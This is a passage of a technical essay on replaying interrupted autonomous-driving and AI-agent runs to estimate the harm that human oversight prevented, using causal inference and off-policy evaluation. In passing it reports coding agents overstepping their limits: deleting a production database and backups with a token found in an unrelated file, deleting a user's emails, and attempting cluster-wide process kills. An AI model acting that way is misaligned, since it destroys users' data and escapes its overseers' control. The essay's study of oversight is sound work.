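# Counterfactual replay of interrupted AI runs as a way to estimate the harm humans prevented

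## The question replay is meant to answer

Counterfactual replay estimates what an automated system would have done if nobody had stopped it. Engineers restart the system from the moment of interruption, in a simulator or a copy of its working environment, and record whether harm follows. Google used the method on its test cars as early as 2015, when it reported 13 simulated contacts (collisions or touches) that occurred in the replay of a takeover but not on the road. Researchers now apply the same idea to AI agents, programs in which a language model pursues a task by issuing commands, reading the results and choosing what to do next.

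An incident in Austin, Texas, illustrates the problem. In June 2025 Tesla began carrying invited passengers there in self-driving cars with an employee in the front passenger seat. Near the end of one ride, the car turned in to drop off its passenger just as a UPS truck was reversing into the same space. The employee pressed a stop button on the touchscreen, and the car halted without a collision. Reuters reported that none of the incidents riders filmed in those first days involved an accident (Carrier Management, 2025).

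Futurism reported that the monitor's button press had avoided a collision. Aregay agreed in *First Safety-Critical Tesla Robotaxi Intervention Captured on Video*, but also collected comments from Tesla enthusiasts who were less sure. One denied that it was a real intervention, and another thought the car would have stopped by itself, though quite possibly not before touching the truck. Nobody can settle from the video whether the press mattered, because it shows the car stationary and the truck still reversing after the press, not what would have happened without it.

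The same difficulty arises with agents. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of a small software company, PocketOS, together with its backups, in nine seconds. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) reports that the developer Jer Crane had given the agent a routine task in a staging environment (a practice area separate from the live system). When a credential did not match, the agent looked for a fix and found an access token in an unrelated file. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that a 30-hour outage followed. Nobody stopped this agent, so its outcome is known. Suppose instead that Crane had been watching and had closed the session before the deletion command ran. The database would be intact, and the log would end with the pending command. A reader of that log could argue that the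 server would have refused the token, or that the agent would have paused to ask, and the deletion that happened in the real case would seem like a pessimistic guess.

People do stop agents in this way. In February 2026, Summer Yue, alignment director at Meta, had to shut down an agent at the computer hosting it while it was trying to delete her emails (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1542*, 2026). Nobody knows how many more emails the agent would have deleted. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists attempted migrations against a production database among the misbehavior in Anthropic's internal incident log.

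### Why interruptions are hard to count

The Tesla employee acted as a safety operator, the trained person in a test vehicle who watches the automated system and can take control. More often, the operator sits behind the steering wheel and takes over the driving. A disengagement, or takeover, is the moment a car's automated driving switches off, whether the operator or the system causes it. For an AI agent, the corresponding event is a halted run, a task that a person or a safeguard stopped before it finished.

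Either event leaves a trajectory, the recorded sequence of the system's observations and actions. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, a benchmark for AI models that diagnose or supervise agents, write it as τ = (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …), where each a is an action and each o is the observation that came back. An interruption cuts this sequence short. A simulator, software that computes how a scene develops around the system, can supply a substitute for the missing part. For an agent, a restored copy of the files and databases it was working on often serves this purpose. Each simulated run from the cut onward is called a continuation, and continuations from the same point can end differently.

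When a human interrupts an AI run, the record ends before it can show whether harm would have followed. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, acknowledged a similar problem for the test cars of Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's self-driving project. They noted that what happens to a car with an operator on board may differ from what would have happened to the same car alone. An operator who prevents every crash and an operator who is never needed both leave a record with no collisions.

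Counting interruptions does not show how much harm they prevented. California for years required companies to report disengagements of self-driving cars, and IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* totaled the reports for 2016. Nine companies had reported 2,578 disengagements, none of which ended in an accident. The total would be the same whether the disengagements prevented 2,578 crashes or none. Waymo drove over 95 percent of the miles but reported only 124 of the disengagements, less than 5 percent. The totals can't show whether its cars were that much better or its operators and reporting rules were different.

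Replay gives some idea of how misleading such a count can be. Schwall and colleagues found no simulated contact in more than 99.9 percent of Waymo's disengagements. This share can't be applied to the 2016 total, because Waymo counted every switch-off of the automated mode, most of them for reasons unrelated to safety. The California Code of Regulations defined a disengagement more narrowly, as a deactivation when a failure of the technology was detected or when safe operation required the driver to take immediate control.

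In 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses the tests, dropped the disengagement count. Disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. The department described the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, which is hard to reconcile with the regulation's narrower wording. Companies must now report takeovers that respond to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that keeps the automation from doing its part of the driving reliably. This event is better defined, but a list of such takeovers still doesn't show which failures would have ended in a collision.

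Counts of blocked agent actions have the same weakness. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents three actions by the company's coding agent as incidents that an automated check "prevented". One was an attempt to kill processes across roughly two thousand units of a computing cluster. That attempt seems clearly harmful, though this judgment rests on reading the command, not running it. Anthropic also reports that about 10 percent of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included at least one denial, and takes this as evidence that the check is useful. But a check that often blocked harmless commands could produce the same figure.

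Success after an interruption is also an unreliable measure. It is easy to credit the interruption, but many of those runs might have succeeded without it. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) makes this point about methods for rescuing agents in trouble. An interruption can also cause harm. The stopped Tesla was in the path of a reversing truck, and a different truck driver might have hit it. Any estimate of prevented harm has to subtract the harm the interruption caused.

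### Three uses of replay

Developers replay interrupted runs for more than one purpose, and a replay that serves one of them well may serve another badly.

Most replays are used to find faults to repair. When a simulated continuation reveals poor driving, Waymo's engineers use it to develop and test a change to the software, and they add the scene to a library for testing later versions. For agents, Canale and Soulis restore the environment to its state before a suspect step, replace the agent's action with a different one, and let the same agent carry on. If the agent now succeeds where it kept failing, the replacement was a repair. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that such an experiment is necessary because someone who only reads a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something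 that happened alongside it. Finding faults doesn't require a representative sample of cases, because any realistic scene in which the car drives badly is worth fixing, however rare it is.

Replay can also help to predict how a system would perform unsupervised. For this, the developer replays every interruption, adds the simulated contacts to the actual collisions, and divides by the miles driven. Schwall and colleagues replayed Waymo's 2019 disengagements with the software that was on the car at the time. They judged that using the newest version might mislead, because engineers had improved it by studying those same disengagements.

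To measure what the overseers achieved, the replay has to use the old software, because only that version can show what that car would have done on that day. Collisions are also counted differently than in a forecast of unsupervised driving. If a car is hit after a takeover just as it would have been without one, the collision counts in full towards the forecast, but the operator prevented no harm. Waymo's data include two collisions after a takeover that, according to the replay, would have been moderately more severe without it. A forecast would count the more severe versions instead of the real ones, while an estimate of the harm prevented would count only the difference in severity.

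Few studies try to measure this directly. *RESCUE* (2026) comes close for robots by asking whether a monitor's alarm is worth acting on. The part of ReplayRCA in which a supervisor model watches a run live also comes close. Much of the relevant evidence comes from people who wanted to fix a system or forecast its performance, so it needs reinterpreting for this question.

### Steps common to all replays

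Whatever the purpose, a replay goes through five steps:

1. Save the state. For a car this means its position, orientation, speed and acceleration at the moment of disengagement, along with the recorded sensor data. For an agent it means the files, databases and conversation so far, and also less visible things such as the current position in a stream of random numbers, which Pakhomov and Nijkamp count as part of the state.
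2. Remove the interruption. The operator's braking and steering drop out of the record, or the agent's pending command goes ahead.
3. Continue the system. The driving software runs on for a few seconds of simulated time; an agent works until it declares the task complete or exhausts its budget of steps.
4. Model how the surroundings respond. Other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians would have reacted to a car that behaved differently.
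5. Classify the outcome. In a driving replay the analyst checks for contact and then grades its severity by what the car hit, at what speed and at what angle. In ReplayRCA a program compares the final state of the database with what the task required, down to the cent for refunds.

The fourth step causes problems that are easy to overlook. Schwall and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a car with another vehicle behind it begins to slow for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The operator sees that the pedestrian does not intend to cross, takes over and resumes speed. In the replay, the automated car keeps slowing. The simulator moves the vehicle behind along its recorded path without braking, because its driver had no reason to brake on the real road, and it hits the simulated car from behind. This collision is an artifact of the simulation, since a real driver would probably have slowed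 down.

Waymo's remedy was a road-user model, a model of how other people on the road respond to the simulated car. When the simulated car's path overlapped with someone else's recorded path, the analysts replaced the recording with a modeled reaction, limited by human response times and by how hard a person can brake or swerve. The published results use a single response for each situation, although a slightly slower reaction can turn a near miss into a contact. The paper acknowledges that drivers in identical situations differ. It describes the simulations as informative but not definitive.

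The difficulties of replay are different for agents than for vehicles. ReplayRCA uses an artificial back office with customers, orders and refunds, where every tool gives the same result for the same input. The implementation repeats each recorded action and checks that each observation is byte-for-byte identical before anyone intervenes. This setting has no other road users or colleagues to model. A replay of a real halted run at a company would have to account for colleagues who edit the same database and customers who answer emails.

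The agent is less predictable than the environment, since a language model may choose differently when it restarts from the same point. Canale and Soulis therefore draw five continuations with the replacement action and five with the agent's original action, which they call a placebo. The placebo is meant to keep a diagnoser from taking credit for luck. It also shows how the run tends to end when nobody interferes, which is what matters for judging an interruption. The *RESCUE* evaluation starts with four continuations per checkpoint and goes up to sixteen where the result is close.

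### Who wants the number

Developers want an estimate of the harm humans prevented when they decide whether to take the operator out of the car. At present, anecdotes weigh heavily in that decision. Fortune (2025) treated one near-accident, in which a car drove towards an oncoming train, as proof that Tesla's robotaxis still needed human monitors. Potter, in *Tesla Robotaxi Pushes Through Austin Bollards*, reported that 14 of Tesla's vehicles operated unsupervised in June 2026, down from 25. A company moving cars in and out of supervision would like to know how much harm the monitors prevent, preferably before removing them.

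Regulators face the question at the next stage. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules in April that require a manufacturer to test with a safety driver, then without one, before it applies for commercial deployment. Each phase lasts at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles, and the manufacturer must also present a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle and its operation are safe. If the miles with a safety driver are uneventful, the reason may be that the car drives well or that the driver prevented accidents. A credible replay of the takeovers would help regulators distinguish between these explanations.

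The question also matters to people who pay wages for oversight of agents or lose output to it. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of its permission requests, which suggests that many have stopped reading them. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, one request per session showed a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time, while the automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The study is a sound measure of detection because the experimenters planted the danger themselves, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary sessions contain such a command or how much harm it would do if it ran. The benefit of interruptions also has to be weighed against the output they delay. Anthropic reports that, among business customers, users of the automated check complete about 25 percent more code changes, though people who adopt it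 may differ from those who do not.

Canale and Soulis build this trade-off into their scoring. A supervisor model loses five points each time it intervenes, on a scale where turning certain failure into certain success is worth a hundred. The five-point penalty is a convention. A company that wanted to set its own penalty would need to know how much harm its halted runs would have done if they had continued.

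## What prevented harm means in causal terms

### A sum that can turn negative

Prevented harm is a sum over interruptions:

prevented harm = Σᵢ [hᵢ(0) − hᵢ(1)]

Here hᵢ(1) is the harm that occurred with interruption i, and hᵢ(0) is the harm that would have occurred without it. Each h is weighted by severity, so a scraped bumper counts for less than a broken leg. The value of hᵢ(1) comes from the accident record, and hᵢ(0) has to come from replay, averaged over the continuations if there are several.

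A term in this sum is negative when the interruption did more damage than it prevented. In October 2018, a Waymo test car was driving itself in Mountain View, California, when a car on its left began to change lanes. According to Waymo's collision report (2018), the test driver took over and steered right, colliding with a motorcyclist who had just entered the right-hand lane to overtake. The motorcyclist reported injuries. Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) describes a simulation in which the automated system avoided the collision by slowing down and moving over slightly within its lane. If the simulation is right, h(0) is zero and h(1) is an injury. However, the post doesn't explain how the simulation modeled the other two drivers, and Waymo had an interest in finding that its software would have avoided the collision.

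One takeover that causes harm can outweigh many that prevent it. Suppose twelve takeovers each prevent a minor contact, with weight 1, and one causes an injury, with weight 20. The net harm prevented is 12 − 20 = −8. If the injury had weight 10, the total would be +2, so its sign can depend on the severity scale as much as on the replay.

### What usually follows and what would have followed

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, which Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, apply to AI. All three have a version for takeovers:

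- Association concerns patterns in data that someone has merely observed. How often do stretches of driving without a takeover end in a collision? Most of those stretches were easy, so the answer reveals little about the moments when operators stepped in.
- Intervention concerns the effect of changing something in general. How often would collisions follow if a rule forbade takeovers in a certain kind of situation, whatever the operator thought? A randomized experiment can answer this.
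- A counterfactual concerns one episode that has already happened. Would this car have hit that truck? No experiment settles it, because nobody can run the same afternoon twice.

To answer a counterfactual question, Pearl uses a structural causal model, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and a noise term that stands for everything the model leaves out. The values of the noise terms determine the whole episode. The first step in answering the question, abduction, is to infer those values from what actually happened. The second, action, is to change the one thing in question, here by deleting the human takeover. The third, prediction, is to run the changed model forward with the inferred values.

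Many simulators skip abduction. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, make this complaint about world models, neural networks that generate the future of a scene from its present state and a chosen action. Let H be the recording up to the moment of the change, F⁺ the recording after it, a′ the alternative action and w the true state of the world, including what no camera had yet picked up. A world model that sees only H and a′ computes

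p(Y | H, a′) = ∫ p(Y | w, a′) p(w | H) dw,

which describes what usually follows. The counterfactual is

p(Yₐ′ | H, F⁺) = ∫ p(Y | w, a′) p(w | H, F⁺) dw.

The formulas differ only in the evidence they use about w. Suppose a car is waiting in a side street when the operator takes over. In situations like this one, the waiting car pulls out one time in ten, and without a takeover the automated car would hit it each time. The probability of a collision across such situations is therefore 10 percent. But if the recording after the takeover shows the waiting car pulling out, the probability for this episode is close to 100 percent, and if it shows the car staying put, the probability is close to zero. Zhang and colleagues built a driving benchmark to measure the gap between the two estimates.

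In causal terms, Waymo's practice of moving other road users along their recorded paths is a crude form of abduction. It works only to the extent that those people would have behaved the same without the takeover. The driver in the side street may have pulled out because the operator braked and left a gap. Zhang and colleagues analyze only about the first second after the change of action, since other drivers need roughly that long to react. The rear-end collision that Schwall and colleagues traced to the simulation happened because the simulation followed the recorded paths for longer than that.

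The takeover is evidence about the situation. An operator may step in because a pedestrian looked distracted, which the log doesn't capture, and the situation was then more dangerous than it appears from the log H. Conditioning on H alone gives the right interventional answer only if the operator's choice provides no further information about the world.

### How many takeovers were necessary

For a single takeover that ended safely, one can ask how likely it is that harm would have followed without it. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, call this the probability of necessity (PN). Generally, it is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without some event, given that both did occur. With a takeover as the event and a safe ending as the outcome,

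PN = P(no safe ending without a takeover | takeover, safe ending).

Frequencies don't determine this number, even when they come from a perfect experiment, but they limit it. Suppose a coin toss decides in each risky situation whether the operator may take over. Let s₁ be the share of safe endings with a takeover and s₀ the share without. If s₁ is at least as large as s₀, Tian and Pearl's bounds are

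(s₁ − s₀) / s₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(s₁, 1 − s₀) / s₁.

If 98 percent of the cases with a human takeover end safely and 80 percent of the others do, then between 18.4 percent (0.18/0.98) and 20.4 percent (0.20/0.98) of the safe takeovers were necessary for the safe outcome.

Of 1,000 situations with a takeover, 980 end safely and 20 end in harm. Since the coin made the groups comparable, about 200 of the 1,000 would have ended in harm without the takeover. Nobody knows how many of the 20 harmed cases are among those 200. If all of them are, the takeovers prevented harm in 180 cases, or 18.4 percent of the 980 that ended safely, and caused none. If none of them are, the takeovers prevented harm in 200 cases, or 20.4 percent of the 980, but caused harm in 20 cases that would have ended safely.

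In both scenarios the number of harmful endings falls by 180. The experiment therefore determines the prevented harm, up to sampling error, but not how many takeovers were necessary. The same is true when harms are weighted by severity, because prevented harm is the difference between two averages and each half of the experiment measures one of them. A company that wants only the total doesn't need to know about individual cases.

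If we assume monotonicity, meaning that a takeover never turns a safe ending into a harmful one, the bounds on PN narrow to a single value. All 20 harmed cases would then have ended badly without the takeover too, so PN equals its lower bound, 18.4 percent. The motorcycle collision in Mountain View shows that this assumption can fail, if Waymo's simulation is right. But a rare exception barely changes the figure. If the takeover caused one of the 20 harmful endings, PN is 181/980, or 18.5 percent. Without monotonicity, the data can't narrow the bounds any further unless other assumptions are added. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) tightens them by using whatever the analyst knows about the causal structure as constraints on the calculation.

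Operators take over when a situation looks bad, not at random. Suppose that in 10,000 risky situations they take over 1,000 times, with 980 safe endings and 20 harmful ones, and leave the car alone 9,000 times, with 9 harmful endings. A naive comparison makes takeovers look dangerous, because 2 percent of them end in harm, against 0.1 percent of the other situations. Suppose also that a trustworthy replay or experiment shows that 300 of the 10,000 situations would have ended in harm if nobody had ever taken over. Nine of those 300 were among the situations operators left alone, so the other 291 were among the 1,000 takeovers. At most 20 of those 291 ended in harm despite the takeover, so at least 271 ended safely. The probability of necessity is therefore between 271/980 and 291/980, or 27.7 and 29.7 percent. Tian and Pearl give the general formula for combining the two kinds of data.

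In an example with contrived numbers, a man died after taking a drug. In a randomized trial, 16 of 1,000 people given the drug die, compared with 14 of 1,000 people not given it, which suggests that the drug caused 12.5 percent of the deaths among its users. Among people who choose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users die, compared with 28 of 1,000 non-users. Together, the two data sets imply that every user who died would have lived without the drug, because the terminally ill patients in the example avoid it. Accounting for who chose the drug can therefore raise the estimated share of users' deaths it caused from 12.5 to 100 percent. The same issue applies to AI runs because operators choose just as deliberately when to take over.

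### What takes the place of the interruption

The estimate of how much harm an interruption prevented depends on what the overseer is assumed to do without it. The overseer might skip this interruption but remain free to make later ones, act a little later, or be absent altogether. Suppose an overseer halts an agent when it starts looking for credentials in unrelated files. Left alone, the agent would have deleted a database, a harm of weight 100, but an overseer who let the first sign pass would still have caught it in time in 70 percent of cases. The halt prevented an expected harm of 30 if later halts are allowed, 100 if there is no overseer, and 0 if the overseer would have halted the agent two steps later, still before the deletion.

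Medical statisticians have met the same ambiguity in micro-randomized trials, which randomly assign a treatment, such as a phone message, repeatedly and often hundreds of times per participant. *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (2019) proposes measuring the effects of "excursions", short departures from the trial's normal protocol. In one such excursion, a participant gets the treatment now and then none for the next m decision points. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) describes the comparison as following the existing schedule up to a certain point and then departing from it in one of two ways. For oversight, this means keeping everything the overseer did before the interruption and specifying what the overseer does afterwards.

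The harm one takeover prevents also depends on when the operator usually takes over, as *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) points out. If an operator takes over at every hesitation, skipping one takeover may do little harm because the others keep the car out of danger. The same takeover may prevent far more harm if the operator usually waits for real danger. A figure for harm prevented per takeover at one company therefore can't simply be applied to another company's operators.

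The choice of how to treat later interventions sometimes makes no difference. *Doubly Robust Estimation of Causal Excursion Effects in Micro-Randomized Trials* (2024) notes that the definition of the effect doesn't involve later treatments when only the most immediate outcome counts. A driving replay that covers a few seconds leaves little time for a second takeover, but an agent that would have worked for another three hours could have met several more checks.

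Whether the replay allows later safeguards also affects whether the sum over interruptions makes sense. Suppose a human halts an agent that is about to delete a database, and an automated filter would have blocked the deletion a moment later. If the replay allows the filter to act, the halt prevented nothing and the sum is zero, although the database would be gone without any oversight. Zero is the right answer for a company deciding whether to keep the human as well as the filter, but it is badly wrong for a company thinking of removing both.

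### Fresh luck or the same luck

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a sampler picks one at random according to those probabilities, so a restarted agent can act differently. Fresh sampling draws new random numbers for each continuation. Another method reuses the same random numbers, so that the interrupted and uninterrupted versions of the run differ only through the interruption and its consequences.

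To hold the noise fixed, one has to separate it from the probabilities. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, proposed a way to do this for any choice among a finite number of options:

choice = the option j with the largest value of log pⱼ + gⱼ.

Each gⱼ is an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution, computed as −log(−log u), where u is a uniform random number between 0 and 1. The formula selects each option j with probability pⱼ. If the probabilities change, reusing the same g values in the formula gives the choice the sampler would have made with the same luck.

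Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) illustrate the effect with two tokens in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*. A model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4, and the sampler picks A. A change in the text then raises A to 0.7 and lowers B to 0.3. Sampling with new noise would now pick B 30 percent of the time. With the original noise, the sampler is certain to pick A again, because A won before and its probability has risen relative to B's. Oberst and Sontag call this property counterfactual stability, meaning that an option that lost can win in the counterfactual only if its probability grew relative to the winner's.

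For a single run that originally picked A, fresh sampling gives B a 30 percent chance, while replaying with the same noise gives it none. The difference disappears over many runs. Of 100 original runs, the 60 that picked A pick it again with the same noise, and a quarter of the 40 that picked B switch to A. The total for A is therefore 70, the same as fresh sampling gives on average.

Oberst and Sontag prove more generally that averaging the counterfactual outcomes over episodes drawn from the original way of acting gives the expected outcome under the new one. This holds only if the analyst doesn't select episodes by their outcomes. An analyst who replays only the takeovers that ended safely, as the probability of necessity requires, will in general get different answers from the two methods.

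Sharing noise between runs can also reduce how many runs a comparison needs. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) compared language models on standard tests with shared and with separate noise. With shared noise, the comparison needed up to 75 percent fewer samples to reach the same conclusions. The expected difference in scores stayed the same, because sharing noise changes which outputs are paired but not how often each output occurs. But when a judge compared outputs pair by pair, sharing noise could change the win rate, however many samples were drawn. Similarly, sharing noise doesn't change the expected amount of prevented harm, but it can change the number of halts that prevented something, because that number depends on which continuation is paired with which original run.

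A long text can diverge from the original after a small change, even when the model reuses the same sampling noise. Chatzi and colleagues had a model write a story about a Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island and loses everything. They then changed her name to Maeve and had the model regenerate everything after the first sentence with the same noise. The next sentence came out the same, but the story ended with Maeve and her lost love reunited. An equally trivial change might turn an agent's harmful run into a harmless one.

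After a human halts a run, the agent produces no more tokens, so there is no later sampling noise to recover unless the system saved the state of its random number generator. Holding the noise fixed makes more sense when the human corrected the agent and it carried on. If nobody saved the noise, the method of Ravfogel and colleagues can infer values consistent with the text the model wrote.

The Gumbel rule is itself an assumption. Oberst and Sontag show this with four possible next states, whose probabilities are 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2. A different action would change them to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. One kind of sampler lays the states side by side on a line from 0 to 1, gives each a length equal to its probability, and picks the one on which a random number falls. Given that state 2 occurred, the counterfactual result is state 3 if the states lie in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, and state 4 if they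 lie in the order 1, 2, 4, 3. Both orders produce identical data under each action, so no experiment can distinguish them. The Gumbel rule excludes state 3, because its probability fell while that of state 2 stayed the same, which seems sensible but isn't required by the data. An evaluator can at least choose the sampler for a language model, but nobody can choose how chance works on a road.

An analyst can avoid picking one causal model by computing bounds that hold for all of them. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that without further assumptions such bounds often run from 0 to 1, and that the uncertainty compounds over many steps. It narrows the bounds by adding two assumptions, one of which is counterfactual stability. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti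 (2026) extend the bounds to cases where the probabilities are estimated from limited data. They looked for changes of action that would have improved a recorded run on Frozen Lake, a small navigation task. Under the least favorable causal model, the changes chosen with the Gumbel rule scored −4.8 on average, and those chosen with the bounds scored 34.6. This robustness makes the estimates less precise. In another task the true average was 333, and the bounds averaged 249 and 387 even when the probabilities were known exactly.

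If the model of the environment is wrong, the counterfactual estimate can be wrong too, however the noise is handled. Oberst and Sontag tested a treatment policy on 1,000 simulated sepsis patients, using a learned model that left out blood glucose. The policy looked better than the simulated doctors in the counterfactual estimate but was actually worse. About 10 percent of the patients died but, according to the model, would most likely have lived under the policy. Reading one of these cases exposed the mistake, because the policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low.

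### Sets of outcomes with a guarantee

Several replays might include the right answer even when a single replay can't be trusted to give it. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) turns this idea into a procedure called conformal counterfactual generation. In the paper's example, an engineer asks an agent to configure a 5G base station, and the agent reports how the network performed. The engineer then wonders what the agent would have reported after a different request. The record includes the agent's own noise but not the 5G network's, so a neural network infers plausible values for the missing noise from the observed performance, and a simplified simulator reruns the episode with them.

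The procedure repeats this with new inferred values and collects the resulting reports. It keeps a report if its quality score is high enough and it isn't too similar to those already in the set, and it stops once the best score passes a threshold. To choose the thresholds, Farzaneh and colleagues use calibration cases for which they know the true counterfactual. For each setting they count how often the set contains no acceptable match, and they keep only settings that miss so rarely that luck is an unlikely explanation. The guarantee has the form

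P(miss rate ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

The user picks the tolerated miss rate ε and the risk δ that an unlucky calibration sample leads to a bad setting. If no setting passes, the procedure returns nothing.

Before any calibration, single reruns with inferred noise had an average error of 0.15 for data throughput, compared with 0.33 for fresh runs of the simulator and 0.28 for fresh runs of the emulator that stood in for the real network. When another language model was asked which report best matched the true counterfactual, it chose the one with inferred noise in 92 of 100 cases. Using what happened in the episode mattered more than having a perfect copy of the environment. A more realistic simulator still reduced the errors and the number of surplus samples the procedure needed.

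The guarantee holds on average over episodes like those used for calibration, not for any particular episode, and it doesn't identify which report in the set is correct. It also requires true counterfactuals, which Farzaneh and colleagues obtained by rerunning their emulator with the same random seed and a changed request. Agent developers could do the same in a test environment by running each task with and without the halt. No such pairs exist for takeovers on public roads or halts in a company's live systems, so the guarantee applies there only if those cases resemble the ones in the test environment.

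## Statistical estimates from logged runs

The runs that overseers don't stop show what the system does without interruption, so an analyst can use them to estimate what the stopped runs would have done. The general method, off-policy evaluation, uses data gathered under one way of acting to estimate how another would have performed, and it needs no simulator. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) presents it as a method for cases where trying out the new way of acting would be expensive, risky, unethical or illegal.

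The data from interrupted runs come from the system and its overseer acting together. Off-policy evaluation uses these data to estimate how much harm the system would have done alone. Subtracting the harm that actually occurred gives the prevented harm.

### Reweighting the runs nobody stopped

A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Importance sampling takes runs logged under one policy, π₀, and gives more weight to those that another policy, π₁, would have produced more often:

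V = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢYᵢ, with wᵢ = Πₜ π₁(aₜ | xₜ) / π₀(aₜ | xₜ).

Here Yᵢ is the harm in run i, aₜ is the action at step t, and xₜ is everything the log contains up to that step. V is right on average if the log records every cue that influenced both the actions and the harm, and if π₀ has some chance of taking any action that π₁ might take.

The weights can vary enormously when the two policies are different language models. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities that pairs of models gave to the same logged runs. The ratios of these probabilities spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, so one run could outweigh all the others together.

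Removing an overseer is a much easier case, because the agent is the same under both policies. Let eₜ be the probability that the overseer stops the run at checkpoint t. With the overseer, the probability of an unstopped run is a product of the agent's action probabilities, the environment's responses and the factors (1 − eₜ). Without the overseer, it is the same product minus those last factors. Everything else cancels, and the weight is

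w = Πₜ 1/(1 − eₜ).

If the overseer stops a run with 10 percent probability at each of 17 checkpoints, a run that passes all of them gets a weight of 1/0.9¹⁷, or about 6. If the probability is 50 percent, the weight is 2¹⁷, or 131,072, and a log of 100,000 runs would contain fewer than one finished run on average.

The problem is milder if the log shows when each harm occurred, because the analyst can then weight each harm using only the checkpoints the run had passed by that time. With a 50 percent chance of a stop at each checkpoint, a harm just after the third one gets a weight of 8, even if the overseer stopped the run later. Jiang and Li warn that the variance still easily grows exponentially with the number of steps.

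The cancellation fails if the agent behaves differently when it knows that something may stop it. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AGENT-RISK* with a gate, an automatic rule that acts on commands with a high risk score. When they announced the gate in the agent's prompt, 181 of 400 runs ended in an abort, more than predicted from logs of runs without the announcement. An agent that expects a human to catch its mistakes might likewise become more or less careful once the human is gone.

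The analyst also has to estimate the stopping probabilities eₜ from the log, because there are no published values for a human overseer, and small errors multiply across checkpoints. If the true probability is 10 percent per checkpoint and the analyst uses 12 percent, the weight after 17 checkpoints is 8.8 instead of 6. Weighted importance sampling, which divides by the average weight, removes this error if it is the same for every run, but not if the analyst overestimates the probability for some kinds of run and underestimates it for others.

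### A worked example

Suppose overseers face 1,000 risky states that look alike in the log and make one decision in each. They stop the run in 900 cases and let it continue in the other 100, of which 20 end in harm. Stopping a run causes no harm.

The probability of a stop is 0.9, so each run left alone has a weight of 10. The 20 harmful runs therefore count as 200, the number of harms expected if nobody had stopped anything. Since 20 harms happened anyway, the overseers prevented an estimated 180. Applying the 20 percent harm rate to the 900 stopped states gives the same figure.

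Only the 100 unstopped runs among the log's 1,000 entries provide information about harm. Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions, gives a 95 percent interval of 13.3 to 28.9 percent for the harm rate, or 120 to 260 prevented harms. Jiang and Li also describe a stricter interval, based on Hoeffding's inequality, that makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. For the same 100 runs, it gives a range of 58 to 302 prevented harms. Jiang and Li find that such strict intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice.

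### Predicting the missing outcomes

Model-based estimation uses the unstopped runs to fit a model m(x), which predicts the harm that would follow from state x if nobody intervened. The analyst then averages the predictions over all states, stopped or not:

V = (1/n) Σᵢ m(xᵢ).

Suppose the log in the example does distinguish 500 states in which the agent is about to delete something from the 500 others. Overseers let 20 of the deletions run, and 12 ended in harm. They let 80 of the others run, and 8 ended in harm. The model then predicts a harm rate of 60 percent for deletions and 10 percent for the rest. At those rates, the 480 stopped deletions would have caused 288 harms and the 420 other stopped runs 42, so the overseers prevented 330 harms. The first estimate, 180, was too low because it ignored a recorded difference that affected which runs the overseers stopped. Importance sampling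 also gives 330 if the weights differ by kind, at 25 for deletions and 6.25 for the others.

Simple counting works when there are two kinds of state. In a real log almost every state is unique, so the model has to generalize from some states to others. Jiang and Li point out that the resulting estimates vary little from sample to sample but can be biased, and that the size of the bias usually can't be measured from the data.

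The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses the unstopped runs to correct it:

V = (1/n) Σᵢ [m(xᵢ) + cᵢ/(1 − eᵢ) · (Yᵢ − m(xᵢ))],

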